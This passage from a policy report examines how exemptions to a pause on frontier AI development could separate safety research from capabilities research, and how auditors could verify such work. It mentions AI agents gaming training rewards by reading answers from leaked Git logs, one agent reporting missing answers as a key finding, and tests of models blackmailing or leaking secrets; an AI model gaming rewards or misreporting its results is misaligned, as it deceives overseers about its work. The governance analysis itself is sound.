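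The rule would also change companies' incentives. Patel expects them to release less as AI research speeds up, because a release takes a lot of work, including safeguards, product design and legal review, that doesn't help build the next model. Releases may also provoke the public if each new model threatens more jobs. Under his rule, a company that skipped this work could not use the model to build the next one. The rule would already affect Anthropic, which has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse.

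The two versions treat safety research differently. Patel's restriction applies to building a successor, so a company could test an unreleased model and, on a literal reading, have it do safety research that did not contribute to the next model. Alignment methods are harder to classify, because people usually develop them to train the next model. Brinton's restriction covers internal R&D in general, so read literally it would stop an unreleased model from doing any safety research. It would still have to let people study the model, because otherwise no company could prepare one for release.

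Under Patel's rule, the evaluations team could probably have its hacking tests, provided nobody trained the successor on them. Under Brinton's rule, the team would have to wait for the release but could start on the day of the release.

A public release creates another problem, because outsiders can also use the model for AI R&D. A developer could ask a friendly company to run the research and send back the results. elifland and romeo distinguish restrictions on internal use from "uniform" ones, which also cover customers. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, mainly to stop foreign rivals from using them for it. This would probably also hinder alignment researchers at universities and non-profits, who write much the same training code.

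### Coordinated pausing and outright bans

All of these rules could apply to one company at a time. An earlier scheme would have several companies stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set it out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
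4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to run a pause: voluntary action by companies under public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, and a law. OpenAI's slowdown in August followed most of the steps, but its rivals did not have to stop.

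In this scheme, studying the model is a stage of the pause, so it needs no exemption. The scheme is much less specific about using the model to carry out that study, though this mattered little in 2023. If the failed evaluation had revealed hacking ability, new hacking tests would help with the analysis in the fourth step. Whether the developers could use the new model to write them would depend on which activities they had agreed to pause.

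If a law bans the model itself, a list of permitted uses isn't enough to protect safety research. The law also has to let somebody hold the banned system, as MIRI's draft treaty does by allowing special permission for training runs above its limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one such ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

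### Who gets access

Most of these rules specify the uses and let the company choose the users. Anthropic's exemption gives its own safety staff the newest model while outside researchers wait for a release. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, but they would judge the company's precautions rather than do their own research. AI Futures would let companies meet their safety quota by donating compute to outside non-profits, which would help the non-profits run experiments on older models but wouldn't give them the newest one.

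A drafter could limit the exemption to named people as well as named uses. The list might include the company's evaluations and alignment staff and some outside researchers, but exclude anyone working on the successor model. Hacking tests would then be less likely to become training material by accident, because the people who train models would not have them. The rule would work badly at a small company, where the same few engineers do both jobs. Transfers like Anthropic's create another difficulty, because a senior capabilities researcher who joins the alignment team in December still knows in January what would help the next model.

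The rules also combine quite well. Wang's trigger and registration could apply at the start, OpenAI's security conditions could govern each exempt project, and a ban on training with exempt output could stay in force until the pause ended. None of them provides a way to decide whether a project is really safety research, though Anthropic's and AI Futures' exemptions both require that decision.

| Rule | Trigger | What it forbids | What it exempts | Who decides | When it ends | Could the new model write tests for its successor? |
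|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | Using it to enhance future frontier models | Uses that don't enhance future models | A qualified agency can extend the wait | After 60 to 90 days, or later | Probably, if nobody trains on them |
| Anthropic's trial | A model that advances the frontier | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Safety and security work | Anthropic | 14 days after training | Yes, from the first day |
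| OpenAI's slowdown | The July attack and Astra's possible hacking ability | The largest training run, and work without enough isolation or monitoring | Nothing by purpose, but safety work moves first | OpenAI | When each project meets the new conditions | Yes, in a secure environment |
| Wang's rule | A model substantially more capable than the last to finish its wait | Internal use | Safety testing, further training and emergencies | A legislature sets the wait, and an auditor handles emergencies | After 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | Not until the wait ends |
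| AI Futures' rule | Any model less than nine months old | Conducting or assisting AI R&D | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring | Government, with auditors | Nine months after training | Only with the exemption |
| Patel's rule | Any new model | Building its successor | Testing, and safety research that doesn't feed into the successor | The release date settles it | After 90 days of public use | Probably, if nobody trains on them |
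| Brinton's rule | Any unreleased model | Internal R&D | Studying the model for release, by implication | The release date settles it | On public release | Not until release |
| Coordinated pausing | A model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Certain R&D, including at other developers | Analysing the dangerous capability | Developers, a shared auditor or government | When developers meet safety thresholds | Depends on what the developers agreed to pause |

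## Telling safety research from capabilities research

Sorting projects is difficult because many are both safety research and capabilities research. This overlap also affects how much a developer gives up to do safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that commits a share of its compute to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work. In the model, the developer gives up little by committing early unless the safety research also makes models more capable.

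### How one project can do both

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety and capability are much harder to separate in AI than in ordinary software, where people can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one. A more capable AI system has fewer accidents, but it can do more harm if somebody misuses it. Because people like intelligent assistants, training a system to do what people prefer often makes it more capable.

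Repairing faulty training environments is a good example. An environment is software that sets a model a task during reinforcement learning and scores its attempt. When a model games that score, researchers call it reward hacking. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to a program. An agent that reads such a log may find the answer to its task there.

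CMLKevin and Sun want to place staff inside Chinese AI companies to fix these faults, because reward hacking in training can lead to dangerous behaviour later. But a model that can no longer look up the answer has to learn to solve the problem, so the repair probably also makes the model more capable. The companies don't seem to expect this gain, since according to CMLKevin and Sun, project leads prefer to put their senior researchers on capabilities research. An auditor who relied on the companies' labels would class the repairs as safety research and miss the overlap with capabilities research.

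### Training on human feedback

The best-known case of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but people recognise one when they see it. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI, since a system that learns what people want is less likely to pursue a badly written goal.

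OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way, so a technique that researchers had developed largely for safety helped create a mass-market product.

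A regulator at the time could easily have misjudged this work. The researchers' stated purpose was alignment. GPT-3 got slightly worse on some standard tests after the training, so a check using only those tests might have found no gain in capabilities. The feedback stage for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training, so it would have barely shown up in a record of how the company used its chips.

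RLHF may have mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones, but that distinction matters less in a pause that begins at the research-automation threshold. If a model has the knowledge to do AI R&D but doesn't reliably apply it, a method that makes it do so has much the same effect as making the model more capable.

RLHF supports Belrose's view that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, but only for methods that train a model to do what people want. It is weak evidence about work such as protecting a model from theft, which doesn't change the model.

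### Purpose and method

A rule can sort projects by the researchers' purpose, by their method, by the measured effect on capabilities or by where the results go.

Anthropic's 14-day rule classifies research by its purpose. Staff can apply it before a project starts, and safety researchers can use whatever technique suits the problem. The rule catches projects whose teams openly want a more capable model, but it misses capability gains that a team didn't intend, as with RLHF, and capabilities projects that a manager is willing to describe as safety research.

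A drafter can make it harder for teams to disguise their purpose by asking each one to name, before it starts, the result that would count as success. A team that wants agents to lie less, for example, should measure how often they lie. If it mainly measures how many tasks the agents complete, it is probably doing capabilities research, whatever the project is called.

Sorting research by method means classifying it by what a team does, regardless of the team's purpose. For example, a rule could let people run and examine finished models but not train models or produce training data. Such a rule would have covered RLHF from the start, because RLHF involves training a model. MIRI's draft treaty relies heavily on method, since it limits the size of training runs and restricts the larger ones to approved techniques. Inspectors can check method more easily than purpose, because a training run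 leaves plenty of evidence.

But a method rule also stops safety research that involves training, including experiments that check whether an alignment method still works on the newest model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, shows the difficulty. The team studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can find the training pressures that lead to misaligned traits. Its framework expresses those pressures as quantities, and the team tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

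A rule based on purpose would exempt this project, but one based on method would stop it, because the project requires the kind of training that makes models more capable. There is some reason to stop it, since a developer who could measure what makes deception more common could presumably also measure what makes persistence or careful planning more common.

A rule based on research methods also has gaps. People can make a model considerably more useful without training it, by improving the software that gives it tools and divides its work into steps. They can also study a finished model purely to learn what keeps it from being a better researcher.

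### Measuring the effect on capabilities

A third approach is to estimate how much a project's results would improve a model. AI Futures describes a version in which auditors check that a company is using its safety compute for safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capabilities insights to its frontier models. If the gains were large, the government would adjust how much compute companies must spend on safety.

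Judging research by its measured effect on capabilities fits the purpose of a pause most closely. This test could catch accidental gains, and it would allow a training experiment that made a model more honest but no more capable. Its main weakness is that auditors can measure the effect only after the research is done, and by the time they find a large gain, the researchers already know how to reproduce it.

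The most direct way to measure a project's effect on capabilities would be to train two copies of a frontier model, one with the project's results and one without, and compare them. But if the project did improve capabilities, this test would produce the more capable model that the pause forbids. An auditor would therefore have to use small or older models, and the effect may change with size. For example, one training method had worked well on small models but made no clear difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

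An easier option might be to look at the benchmarks that safety researchers try to improve. If a benchmark mostly measures general ability, a better score is poor evidence of safety research. Ren and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models and 27 base models. They began with a table of the models' results on 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined these into one score for each model:

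$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here *B* is the table, with one row per model and one column per test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. *PC₁* is the weights that combine the test results into the single score that captures the most variation between models. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no relation, and a negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They counted any correlation below 0.40 as low. They also compared each benchmark with the compute used to train the models.

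Two of the benchmarks measure alignment in the sense of giving people answers they like. In MT-Bench, an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions. In Chatbot Arena, users choose between the answers of two anonymous models.

| What the study compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and general capability | 0.787 |
| MT-Bench and training compute | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena and general capability | 0.621 |
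| Chatbot Arena and training compute | 0.615 |
| One capability test and another, on average | 0.675 |
| Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams | 0.815 |

MT-Bench was more closely related to general capability than capability tests typically were to one another. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on it, although base models are not trained to be helpful. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

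They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be separate from capability. For every area they looked at, they could find plausible arguments on both sides. A panel of experts who sorted projects by discussion alone would therefore probably make many mistakes.

However, these correlations describe benchmarks, not research projects. If the correlation is high, a company could probably improve its safety score just by building a more capable model, but some projects might improve the score without making the model more capable. If the correlation is low, a project could still advance capabilities. For example, a team might reduce a fault unrelated to ability by inventing a training method that also works for mathematics.

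### What later studies found

Later results depend a great deal on what researchers count as safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and copying themselves. Safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability, as measured by scores from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The earlier study had used the same leaderboard to measure alignment.

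In September, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same ability generally ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to measure the same safety property often didn't. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content and bias, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A property such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad.

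*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to examine benchmarks that had seemed unrelated to capability. Scores on many of them were only weakly related to one another, apart from those on three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. If a regulator averaged such benchmarks into one safety score, the result wouldn't mean much.

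Whether a safety benchmark appears to measure general capability can depend on how it is scored and which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Across 20 models, the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on harmless ones had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 when the R-Judge score was the share of harmless records the model recognised as harmless. That second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models tested, so an auditor who tested only those nine would have wrongly concluded that this score was closely tied to general knowledge.

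Another fault of R-Judge's official score is that a program could get 0.690 by answering "unsafe" every time. That beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could therefore improve a model's score without improving its safety or capability.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group. The later studies support Ren and colleagues' advice to measure the overlap instead of assuming it. They also make it hard to defend an exemption based on improvement in any one safety score. An auditor would do better to measure capabilities directly, especially the ability to do AI R&D.

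### Where the results go

The same finding can help a team that tests models or a team that trains them. A rule based on who receives the results would let researchers work on a project as long as they kept its code, data and findings from anyone building a more capable model. The ban on training with the output of exempt research is a rule of this kind, and it would settle the case of the hacking tests.

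Such a rule controls files much better than it controls what researchers remember when they change teams. Compulsory publication, which AI Futures suggests as a way to avoid classifying projects, wouldn't solve this problem, because it would give every developer the results.

A destination rule, which keeps research results out of training, would normally defeat the purpose of alignment research, since people do that research mainly to improve the next model. During a pause, nobody may build a more capable successor, so developers would lose much less by following the rule. The difficulty would come when the pause ends, because developers would have accumulated new methods and would want to use them all at once.

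### Dean and Larsen's definition

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that companies report how they divide their compute, for example among AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers. A project that improves both safety and capabilities could fit both R&D categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting all such projects as capabilities work.

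By their definition, capabilities compute is compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including when the work also helps safety. Its central examples are:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable AI systems
- running models inside the company to support any of these.

The definition classifies work mainly by its effect, although its examples read more like a list of methods. What happens to the results also matters. Serving customers isn't normally capabilities work, but it is if the company trains on the results. Classifiers that check for misuse have a separate category. Research with minimal effects on capabilities counts as "non-capabilities R&D", and internal evaluations can count as safety compute if they have no significant effect.

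This prevents much of the relabelling that a purpose rule allows. A company gains nothing by adding a safety aim to a capabilities project, or by saying that a better training method also makes models more honest. In a dispute, the company would have to show that its project had no effect on capabilities, because it is the better-informed side.

The cost is that a good deal of legitimate safety research falls outside any exemption that uses the definition:

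- RLHF and most other training that teaches a model to do what people want, because it also makes the model more useful.
- Repairs to environments that reward cheating.
- Training AI systems to find mistakes in other systems' work, if developers can use the same systems to improve training.
- Interpretability research that explains why a model fails at a task and suggests a correction.

Whether other cases count depends on whether one applies the definition or the list of examples. Removing instructions for making dangerous pathogens from training data makes a model slightly less capable, so the definition wouldn't cover it, but filtering data is on the list. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about good behaviour. Writing such documents is data generation, even if the resulting model is no better at anything else.

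Dean and Larsen acknowledge they don't have a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that improve capabilities a lot. They add on AI Futures' blog that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

The wording matters more in an exemption. Dean and Larsen use "any" effect to define capabilities compute, "minimal" and "significant" effects to describe the other categories, and "large" effects to explain what the definition must prevent. Almost any study that improves understanding of a model might have some effect on capabilities, so a strict reading of "any" would exempt little except security, monitoring and some testing. If only large effects counted, most interpretability research would be exempt, and some alignment training might be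 too.

They also designed the definition for a limit on capabilities compute, not a ban. In their illustration, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 4% for non-capabilities R&D before the limit, and 20% and 11% afterwards. Safety research that also improves capabilities can continue within the 20%, where it competes with ordinary capabilities research for compute. In a full pause, the 20% would be zero, so classifying this safety research as capabilities research would stop it altogether.

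*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should persist even if companies reframe their work to avoid the limits, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders still have access to models.

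Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through. That is sensible under a compute limit, where a misclassified safety project can still go ahead, but in a long pause the same error could delay an important project for years. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, they would consider dropping their allowance for "narrow safety activities", much as AI Futures would drop its own exemption.

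They also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. RLHF needed little compute compared with pre-training, which is a good reason to be wary of doing this in an exemption. A new model acting as a researcher might need even less compute to work out a better training method, which the developer could keep to use after the pause. Records of compute use won't reveal this, so the exemption would also have to limit what people may ask the model to work on.

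### Eight projects under four rules

The table applies a simple version of each rule. Under the purpose rule, a project is exempt if its team is trying to improve safety. Under the method rule, people may run and examine finished models but may not train models or make training material. Under the effect rule, a project must stop if its results would make models noticeably more capable. The destination rule keeps results from anyone who trains frontier models. The entries under "Effect" are judgements about the likely outcome, since nobody has measured how most of these projects affect capabilities.

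| Project | Purpose | Method | Effect | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model when it lies | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt if training teams don't get the findings |
| Dangerous-capability tests: measuring whether a model can break into a network | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if only testers and overseers get the details |
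| Training against reward hacking: repairing environments and retraining the model | Exempt | Stops | Probably stops | Stops if the repairs go into frontier training |
| Oversight by AI: training a model to find mistakes in another model's work | Exempt | Stops | Probably stops | Exempt if nobody uses its verdicts as rewards |
| Monitoring: running a model that watches agents for bad behaviour | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if nobody trains on the alerts |
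| Weight security: protecting the model's parameters from theft | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| New test environments: building harder and more realistic tasks for agents | Exempt | Stops | Depends on whether anyone trains on them | Exempt if only testers use them |
| More reliable agents: training agents to make fewer mistakes on long tasks | Unclear | Stops | Stops | Stops if the training goes into a frontier model |

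Weight security is the only project that all four rules exempt unconditionally. Monitoring comes close, and the main condition is that the developer keeps the alerts out of its training data. Both are good candidates for an exemption that has to start before anyone has settled the harder cases.

The rules differ most on training against reward hacking. Only the purpose rule clearly exempts it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blame training that rewarded cheating for the incidents of 2026. Applied strictly, the other rules would stop work on one of the main suspected causes of those incidents. One compromise is to let researchers repair the training environments and retrain a small or older model to see whether it cheats less, but not use the repairs to train a frontier model.

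Of the eight research areas, oversight by AI may have the largest effect on capabilities. Developers struggle to train models on work that nobody can score automatically, and a model that reliably finds mistakes could score that work. The same model could help people check exempt research, so building it would be one of the more valuable projects in a pause. People can easily tell whether it is being used to review research or to reward a model in training, so a rule on how it may be used works better here than a ban on building it.

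Tests of dangerous capabilities can also serve both kinds of research. Open Philanthropy wants more demanding tests that stay hard as models improve and can show that a serious risk is present, not only that it is absent. Capabilities researchers also need difficult tests to tell which of their changes helped. If a report shows that a model fails at the third step of a network attack, a safety team learns how close the danger is, and a training team learns what to work on next. The developer could share the conclusion with its wider staff but let only the testers see the tasks and detailed results.

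It may be better to divide research on making agents more reliable than to classify it as a whole. In Epoch's experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly reported missing answers as a key finding. One kind of training would teach an agent to admit that part of an experiment had failed, and another would teach it to complete the experiment correctly. The first has the better claim to an exemption, but an agent that notices its own failures can try again, so it would probably complete more tasks too.

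A drafter can combine these rules, applying each where it works best. Teams would state their purpose and their measure of success in advance. Projects that only run or examine finished models could start immediately. Those that involve training would use small or older models, and an auditor would measure general ability before and after. No one could use the results of any exempt project to train a frontier model until the pause ended. This would let the reward-hacking team test its repairs, but it would delay what may be the most informative test, the final check on the newest model. If earlier trials on smaller models had shown little gain in ability, a drafter could allow that check on a copy used only for the audit and then deleted.

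## Checking that exempt work is what it claims to be

Any rule for sorting projects depends on facts that only the developer can see, such as which model planned an experiment, what the code did and who received the results. Lifland says outside auditors have to confirm both that the company correctly describes the work they can see and that it isn't doing other work they can't see.

Both parts matter even for a rule that doesn't mention compute. For example, a waiting period fails if staff run the new model on chips that the auditors don't know about, and a requirement to monitor AI agents fails if someone has switched off the monitors on those chips.

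### Compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen have published a detailed procedure for these checks. Under it, a company logs everything that runs on its chips, classifies it, publishes the totals and has an outside auditor verify them.

The log measures work in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour). The entry for a research job records its owner, when it ran, and the type of chip, code and datasets it used. When staff or agents use a model inside the company, the entry records the model, how much text it processed and, in most cases, the full transcript. That entry also links to any AI R&D jobs the model launched, and each job links back to the agent that started it.

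The links are very useful for policing an exemption. If the new model ran an experiment on reward hacking, an auditor could read the transcript in which the model planned it, follow the link to the job, inspect the code, and check whether the company later trained on the model's output.

Some transcripts won't exist, because companies agree not to keep certain customers' data. Dean and Larsen also allow for missing transcripts of internal use. A drafter could remove that allowance for exempt work, since there is no customer privacy to protect when a developer's staff use its own model.

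The company first converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, using Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and racks that it hasn't started using.

Companies could make these calculations in different ways, some more flattering than others. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard, meant to leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. An exemption needs the same balance, because a company that had to count every safety test as capabilities work would have a reason to run fewer tests.

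Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked.

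A sample of 30 is more powerful than it may seem. If a mislabelled project uses a share *s* of the non-capabilities compute, the chance that at least one of *n* random draws lands on it is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

A project using 10% of that compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in a single report. A project using 1% would have a 26% chance, rising to 84% over six reports, or about 12 weeks.

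A mislabeled project could still go undetected after being sampled, because the public would see only the company's description and an auditor would have to compare it with the code. Small projects would seldom be selected, even though some capabilities research needs very little compute, as RLHF did. A drafter could add another sample in which every project has the same chance of selection.

### What the 6% error figure assumes

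Dean and Larsen don't think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is an estimate for a system that was still a proposal in November 2026, and it doesn't apply to a company that only publishes the breakdown.

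A 6% error would also matter more in a pause than under the compute limit that Dean and Larsen have in mind. It could let a company keep a small capabilities programme going when it should have none, whereas under a limit the company would go slightly faster than the rules allowed. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities R&D in their example, and about an eleventh of the 66% that contributes to capabilities.

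*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the 6%. It defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached the lowest level and that the top two weren't yet feasible. Compute use leaves better records than most of what they want to audit, so 6% may still be achievable. But that figure assumes auditors can withstand deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues think the methods for doing so still need research.

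### Publishing everything done under the exemption

The main alternative is AI Futures' fallback of compulsory publication, which discourages companies from hiding capabilities work under the exemption because competitors would get the results too. It works less well for safety research that depends on secret code or algorithms. To keep these secret, researchers might stop running tests like Wen and colleagues' trial on Anthropic's production training system, and could then never learn that an alignment method fails on the real system.

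AI Futures suggests a compromise in which companies would publish all results and most code, but could withhold certain kinds of code that auditors had approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would have the full records and decide case by case. The auditors would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was published. The scheme would start with a small amount of compute, so that the damage would be tolerable even if companies misused all of it.

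Appeals bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, though only for the withheld material. They could also slow research if a team had to wait for a ruling before each experiment. Auditors could reduce the delay by letting the experiment run and deciding afterwards what the company must publish.

The instruction to publish capabilities progress is a bigger problem in a pause. If an exempt project accidentally found a much better training method, publication would give it to every developer, including those in countries that hadn't paused. AI Futures sees this risk in publishing all AI research, and would recommend doing so as part of an international deal but not for the United States alone. A national pause needs a way to keep an especially dangerous finding secret. Secrecy weakens the deterrent, because the company would still have the method when the pause ended,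 so auditors should allow it only for findings that look accidental.

Even if a company publishes its exempt research, a log is still needed so that an auditor can check that the company published everything it did under the exemption and didn't run other projects elsewhere.

Another argument for openness doesn't depend on deterrence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

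Her objection applies only partly to checks on an exemption. An auditor can establish which model a job used and how many GPU-hours it took without settling any scientific dispute. Whether the job was useful safety research is often a matter of opinion, and publication would let other researchers challenge the auditor's view.

### Evaluators inside the company

Logs and published papers are poor evidence of why people did something, but someone working inside the company can ask the people involved. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the company with roughly an employee's access.

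The first partner was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic began giving METR similar access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.

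This access would help with the hardest cases under an exemption. If a team described an experiment as alignment research, an evaluator could ask its members what they would count as success, or find out why a project had been reclassified as exempt the week the pause began.

Evaluators with good access can also disagree with the company in public. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

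METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months after the date in question. A 14-day or even a 90-day waiting period would have ended by then. Embedded evaluators may become faster with practice, but they would still need to report problems to someone who could act, before finishing a public report.

Anthropic doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a project. It describes the safety of its models as its own responsibility, and its staff decide which projects qualify for its 14-day exemption. An evaluator who thinks a project is capabilities research can only say so. A pause enforced by a government could let evaluators suspend a project for a few days while a regulator decided whether it qualified. Evaluators shouldn't make the final decision, because people who work alongside the company's staff every day may find it hard to keep refusing them.

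Evaluators don't fully control what they publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers still can't check that material. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. For an exemption, the regulator should always get the full report, because the redacted evidence may be the code that shows what a disputed project does.

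Another weakness is that a company may pay its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic would prefer funding from a shared pool or the government, but neither exists. In October it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard to reconcile with the Accenture deal.

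Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such relationships and would standardise auditors' contracts, so that companies couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry. That period would be particularly important in a pause, because an evaluator might have seen the best methods of several competing companies.

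Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, added that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An exemption could easily include a test of repeatability, in which two teams of evaluators classify the same projects separately and publish how often they disagreed.

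### Whistleblowers and false reports

AI Futures thinks interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government protected the whistleblowers and harshly penalized companies that cheated. Staff can expose agreements that never appear in a log, including a scheme that the company's leaders don't know about. AI Futures still prefers auditors with extensive access.

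Regular interviews with people chosen at random are better than a hotline alone, because managers can't tell from the interview list who has complained. Contractors and people who have recently left should be eligible too, since they may have less to lose. People would need protection when they give the regulator confidential information in good faith, or non-disclosure agreements could keep the people who know most from speaking.

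However, the new model makes whistleblowing less reliable. A capabilities project used to need a team, and any member could report it. If copies of the model do most of the work, one or two people may be enough to run such a project. Auditors would then have to rely more on transcripts, and on AI systems to read them, because there would be too many for people to read.

Penalties should be large enough to make a company's leaders want to know whether its disclosures are accurate. Dean and Larsen would begin by including compute disclosures in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI with penalties of up to $1 million. They want to move these figures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. That seems right, because $1 million is a thousandth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation.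 Dean and Larsen expect that with more at stake, boards and chief executives would check the figures thoroughly before publishing them.

A company that finds and corrects an honest mistake should face a much smaller penalty than one that conceals one. Otherwise staff would have good reason not to look for mistakes. The rules could also require a named executive to confirm each report, so that a specific person is responsible if it is false.

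### Signs that a company is stretching the exemption

Auditors can't investigate every project in depth, so they need to know which ones deserve attention.

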